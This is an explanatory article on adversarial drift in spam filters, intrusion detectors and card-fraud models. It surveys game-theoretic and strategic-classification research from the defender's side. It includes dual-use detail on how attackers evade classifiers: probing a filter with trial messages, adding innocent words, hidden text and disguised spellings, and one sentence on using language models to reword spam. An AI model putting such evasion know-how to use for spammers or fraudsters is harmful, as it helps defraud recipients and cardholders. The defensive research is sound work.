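# Adversarial drift in spam, intrusion and fraud detection

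## How attackers' responses differ from ordinary changes in data

Spam filters, intrusion detection systems and payment fraud models are classifiers that learn from past examples to label emails, network events or transactions as malicious or legitimate. The accuracy of these detectors depends on new data resembling the data they were trained on, and over time the two diverge. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift and have developed many methods for detecting and correcting it. In spam, intrusion and fraud, some of the drift comes from attackers who change what they send in response to the detector. This is adversarial drift, and methods designed for ordinary change can miss it or respond to it badly.

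### What a detector does and how it errs

An email filter, for example, measures properties of each message, called features, such as the words it contains or the number of links, and combines them into a score. Messages that score above a threshold chosen by the operator go to the junk folder, and the rest reach the inbox. The filter can err by junking a genuine message (a false alarm) or by letting spam through (a missed detection). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more spam through. The detection rate is the share of spam that the filter junks, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine mail that it junks.

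How far an operator can trust a flag depends on both rates and on prevalence, the share of all messages that are malicious. Prevalence is high in email. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 as spam. If a filter with a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 0.2% handles 100,000 messages, 45,000 of them spam, it flags 44,100 spam messages and 110 genuine ones, so a flag is nearly always right. If only 100 of the 100,000 messages are malicious, the same filter catches 98 of them and flags about 200 genuine messages, so about two flags in three are wrong. Card fraud is closer to the second case. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, stress that genuine transactions far outnumber frauds, and warn that investigators might ignore further alerts once too many have turned out false.

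### Three forms of ordinary drift

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift as any change over time in the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the features of an input and Y is its true class. The change can be in the inputs, P(X), in the share of each class, P(Y), or in which inputs belong to which class, P(Y|X). The survey's example is a reader looking for an apartment who wants a program to pick out the relevant articles from a stream of property news.

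- **P(X) changes.** The news site hires a new editor and the writing style shifts. Articles about homes to live in are still the relevant ones.
- **P(Y) changes.** A crisis brings more articles about such homes and fewer about holiday houses, so a larger share of the stream is relevant.
- **P(Y|X) changes.** The reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday. The same article that was relevant last month no longer is.

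In this scheme, only a change in P(Y|X) makes the old decision rule obsolete. Such a change can happen while the inputs look exactly as before, and then nobody can detect it without true labels. In practice, the three forms rarely occur separately. Bayes' rule relates them: P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y)/P(X). *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of drift detectors, points out that a change in any one of these terms forces a change in at least one other.

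Evasion means changing a malicious input so that the detector passes it as legitimate. It first changes P(X|malicious), which in turn changes other probabilities. Suppose that, of the 100,000 messages above, 1,000 genuine ones and 10 spam ones mention an invoice. Spammers then rewrite another 1,000 of their messages as invoices. The overall share of spam, P(Y), stays the same. The share of messages that mention an invoice rises from about 1% to about 2%, which an operator could easily attribute to the end of the month. But the probability that an invoice message is spam rises from 1% to 50%.

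### The three marks of adversarial drift

The only difference described so far between the spammers and the new editor is motive. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three characteristics that distinguish them.

Attackers' responses change only the malicious class. A spammer can rewrite spam but has no control over the genuine mail that other people send. If this holds, the defender can use legitimate traffic as a fixed point of comparison.

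Adversarial drift depends on the deployed detector, because attackers probe it with trial inputs and adjust to its responses. In a toy example adapted from Sethi and Kantardzic, genuine mail comes from established domains and has no suspicious links, while spam fails on both counts. If the filter checks only the domain, the spammer has reason to fix only the domain, and the links still distinguish the spam from genuine mail. If the filter checks both, the spammer fixes both, and the spam now matches genuine mail on everything the filter measures. The same spammer, starting with the same spam, thus produces different drift depending on the filter. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that the detector's designer has some control over the drift that will follow. They recommend keeping some informative features out of the deployed model, since a detector that uses everything may push attackers towards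 data nullification, where no retraining on the same features can separate the classes. They accept that this may make evasion slightly easier.

Attackers change their behavior to make the detector err. Under this definition, a new disguise that the filter still catches does not count as adversarial drift. Ordinary drift is not directed at causing errors, and it sometimes makes a detector's job easier. Attackers can also target the monitoring. An earlier method by the same researchers counted the inputs that fell where the classifier was uncertain, and they show that an attacker would defeat it by staying out of that region.

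Real streams satisfy these conditions only in part. In network traffic, new legitimate behaviour keeps appearing while attackers change tactics because security teams track them. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the drift "permanent, partly adversarial". Cardholders' spending habits also change along with fraudsters' strategies. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026), which describes a system in production at Amazon, handles fraudsters' adaptation separately from non-adversarial changes in the business, such as a rise in the number of available investigators. Honest people do not always stay put either. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bank customers who alter their payment patterns because a credit model exists. The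 marks are therefore best read as describing one component of the drift, which an operator will seldom observe on its own.

### Why drift methods leave out the attacker's response

As early as 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues objected in *Adversarial Classification* that learners built for concept drift allow the data-generating process to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself.

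An ordinary drift learner treats the newest data as the best guide to future data. This is sensible for weather, because the forecaster's model doesn't affect the weather. But the newest missed spam is the spam that beat the current filter. Once the operator retrains on it and the new filter blocks it, spammers have a reason to stop sending it, so deploying the filter makes the attack it was trained on less common. Dalvi and colleagues proposed instead to treat filtering as a game and train the filter against the spammer's expected best response.

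Despite this objection, retraining still helps because it stops the old trick from working and forces the spammer to find another. Old tricks also return. Kaspersky reports that a calendar-based phishing scheme from the late 2010s resurfaced in 2025. But standard methods still have the gap that Dalvi and colleagues identified. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) surveys fifteen drift detection methods and gives a general procedure for them. The program compares a measure such as the error rate with a threshold and, when the measure crosses it, retrains the classifier on a window of recent data, regardless of what caused the change.

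Since 2020, research on performative prediction has studied models whose deployment changes the data they then receive, and Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks as one case of it. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys that model. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss on the initial data, Risk(θ, D_init), whereas the operator bears the loss Risk(θ, D(θ)). Repeated retraining can settle on a performatively stable model, one that is optimal for the data it brings about. The convergence guarantee requires a well-behaved loss function and a D(θ) that varies smoothly with θ, and the stable model need not be the one with the lowest loss. Spammers probably do not meet these conditions, because a small change to a filter may make them switch to an entirely different trick. The basic theory also assumes that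 the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first, but spammers remember earlier filters.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call drift that the model induces performative and all other drift intrinsic. The two can occur together, and ordinary drift detectors cannot tell them apart. Their test is similar to a controlled experiment. It replaces the model's decisions on some inputs with labels that alternate on a fixed schedule, then checks whether the density of inputs follows the labels. It worked well on simulated streams, with false detections in 0 to 20% of runs. But a fraud team using it would have to approve some transactions and refuse others regardless of how suspicious they look, and few banks are likely to agree to that.

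### Evasion and poisoning

The attacks described above leave the detector unchanged, but attackers can also try to change it. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes.

*Influence* describes whether the attacker interferes with training. Causative attacks alter the training data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and work by finding out how the existing detector behaves. *Security violation* describes the type of harm. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs accepted as legitimate, while an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable and the operator may switch it off. *Specificity* ranges from targeted attacks, which focus on one or a few particular inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker accepts any success.

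Rewording a spam message until the filter lets it pass is an exploratory integrity attack. Corrupting the training data so that the next filter marks a company's genuine mail as spam is a causative availability attack. Current papers mostly use the terms "evasion" and "poisoning" where Barreno and colleagues used "exploratory" and "causative". The terms match only roughly, because the exploratory class also includes the probing that comes before evasion.

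Evasion and poisoning call for opposing responses. Operators usually respond to evasion by retraining on fresh data, but a poisoner relies on them doing so. Barreno and colleagues noted that a continuously trained detector adapts better to changing conditions but may also make causative attacks simpler, and that gradual attacks of this sort may be hard to detect. Attackers can also target the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied attacks on a malware classifier together with its drift detector. They found that attacks designed for the classifier work differently against the drift detector, so an operator cannot assume that testing one covers the other.

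### Spam, intrusion and fraud compared

In all three settings, attackers can disguise their activity only in ways that still serve their purpose. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not modify emails to the point where they no longer help to sell the product. Michel and colleagues make the same point about network attacks, where any change to the traffic must still allow the campaign to achieve its goal.

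The settings differ more in what attackers learn from their attempts. Barreno and colleagues warn that an explicit refusal, such as "Request denied", lets an attacker map which inputs the system accepts. Butler and colleagues describe fraudsters who "poke" around for holes in Amazon's system, after which fraudulent orders gather just below the threshold at which the system sends orders to investigators. Malware authors may not need to test their attempts on the target at all. According to earlier research cited in *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, they often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them.

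Defenders get their own feedback, the true labels, more slowly. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly review by Google's incident-response business, put the median dwell time, how long an intruder is present before anyone notices, at 14 days in 2025, up from 11. The affected organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, outsiders did in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. These figures cover only intrusions that were discovered and were serious enough for someone to hire investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that card-fraud investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and that most labels arrive after about a month. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk models, describes observation windows of 120 days or more as common in payment systems.

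| | Spam | Intrusion | Payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | A recipient who clicks, replies or pays | Stolen data, altered systems or a disabled service | Goods or money at someone else's expense |
| What the attacker can change | Wording, sender, links, images, QR codes | Tools, timing, packet sizes, the route through the network | Order value, timing, merchant, account details |
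| What feedback comes back | Clicks and replies; delivery to the attacker's own mailboxes | Connections that succeed or fail; results from public malware scanners | Approval or refusal, often within seconds |
| Who supplies the labels | Recipients who report spam or rescue genuine mail; analysts | Security staff, outside organisations, sometimes the attacker | Investigators; cardholders who dispute a charge |
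| How late the labels come | Minutes to days; for many messages, never | Often weeks; for some intrusions, never | The same day for a few alerts; about a month or more for the rest |

### The operator's cycle

The operator of a detector tests a candidate model on unseen data, deploys it with a threshold, monitors its inputs and outputs, collects labels as they arrive, then retrains and tests again. Gama and colleagues describe the core of this cycle as predicting, diagnosing and updating, and note that the true label may arrive late or never.

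Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a full cycle of detection and retraining in a card fraud system. During the day, a classifier scores authorised transactions and raises alerts on the riskiest. Investigators phone the cardholders and record each alert as fraudulent or genuine. At the end of the day, the company retrains the classifier on those verdicts and on older transactions whose labels have since arrived. The company labels a transaction genuine by default if the cardholder hasn't disputed it after a set number of days, so a fraud that both the system and the customer missed will train the next model to treat similar purchases as genuine.

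Michel and colleagues argue that a defender who waits to measure drift before acting always lags behind an adversary who chooses when to change, and that each model is already out of date by the time the defender replaces it. They prefer to start with features that stay stable over time and that attackers cannot easily alter without spoiling the attack. On UGR16, a dataset of network traffic, models with such features kept their detection performance longer than models with the standard traffic measurements. However, the traffic was recorded, so the attackers could not respond to the new features.

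## Estimating what attackers will change and what it costs them

Michel and colleagues prefer features that attackers cannot easily alter, but the operator still has to work out which features those are. A sensible first step is to list every feature the detector uses and note what an attacker would lose by changing it, including money, effort and business.

### Putting a price on each feature

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, made such a list for spam on Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people review local places. They had 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, and used 15 features that separate the two well. For each feature they set a cost for a change of one standard deviation. Six of the fifteen give the idea:

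| Feature of a review | Change that costs the spammer | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | Fewer | 1 | The link is often the point of the spam |
| Phone numbers | Fewer | 1 | Customers can no longer make contact |
| Rating of the place | Lower | 1 | Fewer people look at badly rated places |
| Author's followers | More | 1 | Followers are hard to acquire |
| Number of words | More | 0.1 | Authors can write at any length |
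| Capital letters | More | 0.1 | The spam works just as well |

Hardt and colleagues call the cost values "rather arbitrary", and an operator's own list will probably be no better. But even a crude list has to record the direction of each change, since removing a link hurts a spammer and adding one does not. Such a list also shows that most of the expensive features are technically easy to change, but expensive because the attack earns less afterwards. Whoever estimates the costs therefore needs to know how the attackers make their money.

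Hardt and colleagues calculate an attacker's cost by summing the signed changes and setting the total to zero if it is negative. Oddly, this means a spammer who loses followers can offset the cost of dropping a link. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, avoid this by summing absolute changes, a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ is the cost of moving feature i one unit away from it. However, their formula ignores direction, so it assigns the same cost to adding a link as to removing one.

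### The spammer's calculation

A price list becomes useful once the operator also knows how much each change would help the attacker. For their filtering game, Dalvi and colleagues wrote down what each side is trying to achieve. The operator chooses a classifier C. The spammer chooses a rule A that turns each spam message x into a disguised message A(x), while genuine mail stays as it is. Each side tries to maximise its own average over all messages:

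- Operator: U_C(C(A(x)), y) minus the cost of measuring the features
- Spammer: U_A(C(A(x)), y) minus W(x, A(x))

In these expressions, y is the true class, U_C and U_A are what the operator and the attacker gain or lose from a decision, and W is the total cost of the changes. In the experiments, the operator gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam message and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each false alarm. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message that got through. The term for measurement cost drops out because measuring the words in an email costs almost nothing.

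The filter was naive Bayes, the standard classifier for spam at the time. It treats features as independent within each class, so each feature adds its own amount to a total score, the log-odds that the message is spam:

log [P(spam | x) / P(genuine | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(genuine)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | genuine)]

Words more common in spam raise a message's score, and words more common in genuine mail lower it. The operator's utilities determine the threshold for flagging a message. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, flagging is worthwhile only if the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must exceed about 500 to 1. The more an operator wants to avoid false alarms, the less a spammer has to lower a message's score to get it past the filter.

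The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from getting through. Finding that set is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast, exact solution, but Dalvi and colleagues give an approximation that can be as precise as the user likes. If every word costs the same to change, the spammer can start with the words that lower the score most.

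Suppose that a message scores 2.4 above the threshold, and that the spammer knows three words typical of genuine mail, which would lower the score by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6. Adding the best two lowers it by only 1.9, but adding all three lowers it by 2.5, which leaves the message 0.1 below the threshold. If getting through is worth 20 and each word costs 1, the spammer spends 3 for a net gain of 17. If each word costs 7, the total is 21, so the spammer gives up and the filter catches the message. The break-even cost is about 6.67 a word. For spammers who can hide the added words from the reader, the actual cost will be far lower.

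Dalvi and colleagues also give a shortcut that can avoid working through the combinations. The spammer needs to remove 2.4 points and can spend at most 20, so the changes must remove at least 0.12 points per unit of cost. At 10 a word, even the best word removes only 0.11 per unit, so no combination can remove enough points within that limit. At 7 a word, the best word removes 0.16 per unit, but the second and third words are weaker, so the full calculation is still necessary.

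The operator can change this result without changing the spammer's costs. If the operator halved the weights of the three words, they would lower the score by a total of only 1.25 and the message would stay flagged. But the words would also lower the scores of genuine messages by half as much, and some would end up in the junk folder.

Retraining has a similar side effect on genuine mail. A word scores −1.1 if it occurs in 10% of genuine mail and 3.3% of spam, since log(0.033/0.10) is about −1.1. Once spammers have put it into half their messages and the operator has retrained, it scores log(0.50/0.10), or +1.6. (These figures count only words that are present. Some versions of naive Bayes also score absent words.) The word now counts against both the spammers who add it and the one genuine message in ten that contains it. Those genuine messages score 2.7 higher than before, which is more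 than the 2.4 points that separated the original spam message from the threshold.

### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's calculation. When a message x′ arrives, the filter works out which original spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities. That sum replaces the ordinary estimate of how likely x′ is to be spam. The estimate for genuine mail stays the same.

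They tested it on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. A simulated spammer used one of three methods. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, the two filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

| Spammer's method | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
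| Adding words at 1 each | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words at 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms at 1 each | 408 | 164 |

Added words defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the adversary-aware filter recovered all of the loss. It recovered less when the attack substituted synonyms, probably because replacing a word that suggests spam removes it, while adding other words leaves it in place. Ordinary differences between email collections did far less damage. When Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a different collection, the results were only marginally worse than after training on that collection itself.

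False alarms also fell, from two to none when the spammer added words. Under the model, a rational spammer would disguise any recognisable spam, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably genuine. The method fails if a lazy spammer sends an undisguised message that would have been easy to disguise, because the formula gives it no chance of being spam and the filter lets it through. Every spammer in the experiment followed the assumed strategy exactly, so the figures of 93 and 164 show what is possible when the operator's model of the attacker is right. Real spam comes from many senders of varying skill, so an operator would want to keep the ordinary filter running too.

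### Why the repeated game oscillated

In a further experiment, the spammer and the filter's operator kept taking turns. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's latest decisions and planned the next disguise against that model. The operator's results alternated between two values and never settled.

This happens because the change of sign in the retraining example repeats every round. The spammer adds the words that look most genuine, and these become common in spam. The next model learns that they indicate spam, so the spammer drops them and picks others. The first words become rare in spam again, the model after that learns that they indicate genuine mail, and the spammer goes back to them. The cycle depends on each model being trained only on the latest round of mail. The adversary-aware filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but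 it did not stop the cycle.

In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton asked whether such a contest has to go on forever, and looked for an equilibrium in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. In their simulation, inputs have six numerical features, and the attacker earns 1 for each malicious input that passes, minus a charge that grows with the size of the change. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, an attacker who changed nothing earned 0.19 on average. With no charge for changes, the attacker made malicious inputs resemble legitimate ones and earned 0.50. At a charge of 0.2 per unit of change, the best disguise they found earned 0.20, hardly more than changing nothing, and raising the charge to 0.7 made little further difference.

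The search covered only a limited range of simple transformations, so a cleverer attacker might have done better. Still, the result suggests that a modest cost on every important feature can remove most of the incentive to evade. Kantarcioglu and colleagues contrast email content, which spammers can rewrite easily, with the sender's network address. Checking addresses and stopping home computers from sending mail directly were expensive for spammers to get round, and the researchers credit these measures with reducing the proportion of spam in 2005.

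The penalty for false alarms mattered even more than the charge. When the operator's penalty for a false alarm was ten times that for a missed attack, the detector let most inputs through, and the attacker earned 0.61 without changing anything.

### How many probes an attacker needs

Dalvi and colleagues assume in all their calculations that the spammer knows every weight in the filter and that the operator knows the spammer's costs. They concede that this is unlikely but think it plausible that each side can make a rough guess. Later work has examined each side's knowledge separately.

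In Lowd and Meek's study, the attacker does not know the filter but has one message that it blocks and one that it passes, and can send trial messages to see which get through. The attacker wants a disguise whose cost is close to the lowest possible. Against a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as naive Bayes does, the number of trial messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, so attacking a large filter can be feasible. If the features can take any value, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as desired. If they are yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, and all changes cost the same, the attacker can always find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum.

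With yes-or-no features, finding out whether a given word matters to the filter can be computationally intractable. The attacker still succeeds, because finding a disguise that needs few changes does not require knowing the whole filter. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended this result to classifiers for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. For example, an intrusion detector might accept everything within a fixed distance of normal traffic. Again, the attacker needs only polynomially many probes and does not have to reconstruct the classifier.

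Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, then simulated an attacker disguising spam to get past them. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could change only English words from a list of either 1,000 or 23,000. In the median run the attacker needed between about 9,000 and 261,000 probes, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million. The median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words, and even the worst changed only 50% more words than the minimum needed.

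These numbers are a poor guide to how safe a filter is. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not begin because swapping words in the message body revealed no feature that mattered. Lowd and Meek think a real attacker would usually get past this by adjusting the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. They designed their method to be easy to analyse, and say someone who knows the domain would need far fewer probes. Their filters also flagged 10% of genuine mail. A filter that people would tolerate needs a higher threshold, which makes evasion easier.

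Ten thousand trial emails cost a spammer very little, but ten thousand trial card payments would be expensive and easy to notice. Lowd and Meek leave open what an attacker can learn when probes cost too much, and whether knowledge of today's filter helps against one that the operator retrains often.

### Planning as if the filter were public

If attackers can learn enough about a filter by probing it, a cautious operator can plan as if they already knew how it works. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) does this with a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The operator commits to a filter, then the sender changes the messages. Kantarcioglu and colleagues had the attacker move first. Brückner and Scheffer object that the operator would then already know how the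 data will change and face only an ordinary training problem.

In this model, the sender wants a low spam score but incurs a penalty for each change proportional to the square of its size. The operator picks the filter that will do best once the sender has responded. This is generally hard because each candidate filter requires working out a new response, but the problem has a simple solution when the sender's loss rises linearly with the score. The best filter is then a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep both classes some distance from its boundary. The target distance is 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for genuine mail. The larger distance for spam allows for the sender's later changes. As the penalty for changes grows, κ falls toward zero and the filter approaches an ordinary support vector machine.

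The model also predicts how much senders will change their messages. At the lowest penalty for changing a message that Brückner and Scheffer tried, the average spam message gained 14.6 words and lost 17.6. At 256 times that penalty, it gained 0.8 and lost 0.9. The model allowed genuine messages to change too, but they hardly did at any penalty, because their senders and recipients want the same thing.

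This study improves on the Ling-Spam experiment by testing filters on real mail that arrived after the training messages, in some cases years later, instead of simulating the spammer. Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 400 old messages and tested it on twenty successive batches from each of four email collections. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Some of the change over those years was ordinary drift, so we cannot attribute all of the filter's advantage to anticipating spammers.

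The order of moves mattered little. Against an earlier filter by the same researchers, which assumes that both sides move at once, the score was 16 to 14. The assumption about the sender's motives mattered more. A version that assumes the sender only wants to harm the operator lost 48 to 9 to the best Stackelberg filter. Spammers want sales, so a filter designed for the worst possible attack guards against many attacks that would sell nothing. The advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as the training set grew, and the calculations took considerably longer. A provider with millions of labelled messages might therefore gain little from the method, which looks more useful where labels are scarce.

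### Strategic classification

The study of Apontador reviews fits a more general theory, which Hardt and colleagues named strategic classification. A decision-maker publishes a classifier, and the people being classified may then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to them and rejection −1, so a person who would be rejected will change their features to gain acceptance only if that costs less than 2. Spammers follow the same rule, but the theory also covers students and borrowers.

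Hardt and colleagues introduce the problem with a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents respond by buying books. The cost of moving from a starting point x to an end point y here has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, which they call separable. For such costs, the best response is to raise the cut-off by the amount that people can afford. If the right cut-off is 50 books and a family can afford to buy 30, the school should ask for 80.

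That advice does not carry over well to spam or fraud. In strategic classification everyone responds to the classifier, whereas in Dalvi and colleagues' model only the spammer does. A deserving family with 60 books can buy another 20 and get in, but a genuine sender whose message falls just short of a raised bar doesn't know the bar exists and won't rewrite the message, so it goes to the junk folder. Raising the bar in a spam filter therefore causes false alarms that are left out if the theory is applied directly.

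Hardt and colleagues proved that when attackers' costs can take any form, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal classifier, one that small adjustments cannot improve. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) adds that a type of classifier that can ordinarily be learned from examples can become unlearnable once people respond to it, even when their costs are very simple. Linear classifiers are among the exceptions, provided that cost behaves like a distance. This exception covers many spam filters, but not the more complicated models that fraud teams use.

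*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows that hiding a classifier can lead the decision-maker to make more mistakes. In the paper's model, people cannot see the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. They sometimes change their features when no change would get them accepted, and the decision-maker then has to learn from altered data. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old classifiers. The factor is ten when γ is 0.9. The proof assumes that some classifier would make no mistakes and that the decision-maker learns the true answer after every decision. Detectors rarely meet either condition, so the result is not a reason for a bank to publish its fraud rules.

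A middle course is to choose at random among several classifiers. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) points out that people then remain uncertain however many decisions they observe, because the choice itself is random. This would limit what attackers can learn by probing a detector.

### When the defender guesses the costs wrong

The other half of the assumption is that the defender knows the attacker's costs. Mistakes about those costs did limited harm on the Apontador data. Hardt and colleagues trained their classifier with one set of costs and let simulated spammers respond according to another. The two sets differed in direction by about 23 degrees, and the true costs included a term that the classifier ignored. The classifier still did better than an ordinary support vector machine when spammers made only small changes. Blending the two classifiers often gave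 a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) reach a much less reassuring conclusion in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*. They prove that for any two different sets of costs, there is some population on which a classifier that is perfect under the first may do no better than chance under the second. They construct that population as a worst case, so the result rules out a general guarantee but does not predict what will happen on real data. They also find large errors in the more natural case of two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and these errors grow with the number of features.

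When costs add up feature by feature and features can take any value, the largest shift an attacker can make in the score is the attacker's gain multiplied by the highest ratio of weight to cost among the features. Dalvi and colleagues use essentially the same ratio in their shortcut, and so do Lowd and Meek when they look for the lowest-cost disguise. Because cost is in the denominator, mistakes about low-cost features do the most damage. Suppose a feature has weight 1 and the attacker gains 20. If the operator believes that a unit of change costs 7 and it really costs 6, the largest possible shift is 3.3 instead of 2.9. If the operator believes it costs 0.2 and it really costs 0.1, the shift is 200 instead of 100.

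Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that assuming the lowest plausible cost everywhere can also fail, even though it seems safe. A classifier built for attackers who can easily change their features has to be strict. In the paper's setting, it rejects deserving people on the assumption that they will adjust their features and get in, but for some of them the cost of adjusting is too high. The problem is likely to be worse with spam, since genuine senders mostly don't adjust at all.

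Their remedy is to specify a set of plausible costs and choose the classifier that performs best in the worst case over that set. The set should be just wide enough to contain the true costs, because a larger set makes the problem harder to solve. They provide efficient methods for linear classifiers. An operator who wants a simpler approach can make a low and a high estimate of the cost of changing each feature, then divide the feature's weight by each estimate. Features with a large ratio at the low estimate are the ones to investigate first.

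Estimates also go out of date, partly because the detector itself changes attackers' costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic. Demand for test preparation and its price fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The paper also simulates two rounds of admissions. In the first, a college that took such effects into account misjudged 27% of applicants, compared with 26% for a college that ignored them. In the second, it misjudged 7%, compared with 24%, mainly because its first rule had made gaming admissions more expensive.

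The simulated college had a correct model of how its rules would affect prices, which no fraud team has, but the same mechanism is plausible in fraud. If a detector treats old accounts as lower risk, criminals have a reason to collect and sell them. As that trade grows, account age may become cheap to fake, even if it was expensive when the operator drew up the list.

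## Recognising evasion in spam and phishing email

Estimates of how much effort evasion takes have gone out of date in email too, because programs can now rewrite messages that a person once had to rewrite by hand. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reviewed spammers' first attempts to beat naive Bayes filters, which Graham had helped to popularise a year earlier. Graham thought spammers could get past such a filter only by adding words typical of genuine mail or using fewer words typical of spam. Their software could already insert random words and misspell suspicious ones. Graham expected only rewriting the pitch in blander language to work, but no software could do this at the time, and Graham wrote that "it would take AI to do that."

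Language models can now disguise spam from filters for a few cents a message, but spammers still use older tricks. Each trick suppresses a signal that filters rely on and leaves a trace that operators can look for.

| Trick | Signal it suppresses | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Added innocent words | The weight of suspicious words in the message | Words that have nothing to do with the offer |
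| Disguised spelling | Matches with known words | Spellings and characters that genuine mail rarely contains |
| Hidden text | The weight of suspicious words, without distracting the recipient | A difference between the message on screen and its source |
| Mass rewording | Repeated text and familiar phrases | Links, senders and schedules that the messages share |

### Telling a disguise from a new topic

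Spam also changes a lot for reasons other than evasion. *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) tracked the words in a spam archive week by week through 2002. A word counted as bursting if it appeared more than four times in a week and its frequency differed significantly from its weekly average (chi-squared test, p < 0.01). "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" burst together in week 18, when a scam about moving money out of a Nigerian bank account was circulating. "Christmas" burst late in the year, while "free" and "click" rose and fell throughout.

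The following April, spammers advertised playing cards of "Iraq's Most Wanted" so heavily that the *New York Times* covered the campaign. The campaign soon died down, and most of the words peculiar to it stopped being useful for predicting spam. The amount of spam also varies. In one person's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

Fawcett treats deliberate disguise as a separate cause of drift. By 2003, spammers were putting stray punctuation inside words and breaking them up with meaningless HTML tags, which a mail program discards when it displays the message.

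A burst test flags both mangled spellings and seasonal words such as "christmas", so the operator has to look at what else changed. Seasonal words also appear in genuine mail, and they come back every year. A new scam usually makes a new offer in plain words, whereas evasion often keeps the same offer and changes the text used to present it. The clearest sign of evasion is a change that recipients cannot see, because honest senders have little reason to alter text that only software will process. A change that follows a filter update can also suggest evasion, but this is weak evidence if the operator updates the filter every day, since any change will then come soon after an update.

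These checks fail when a spammer switches from mortgages to gift cards because filters have learned the word "mortgage". In the mail stream, this switch looks exactly like a new topic. Fortunately, the operator's first response is the same in both cases, to label some of the new messages and retrain the filter.

### Added innocent words

In 2003, adding random dictionary words to spam did little to help it get past filters. Graham explains that such words are about as likely to occur in spam as in genuine mail, so they barely change a message's score. Passages copied from books and news articles were no more effective, because they did not resemble Graham's own mail either. Invented sender names made spam easier to catch, because none of the strangers who wrote to Graham for legitimate reasons were called Krystal or Louella.

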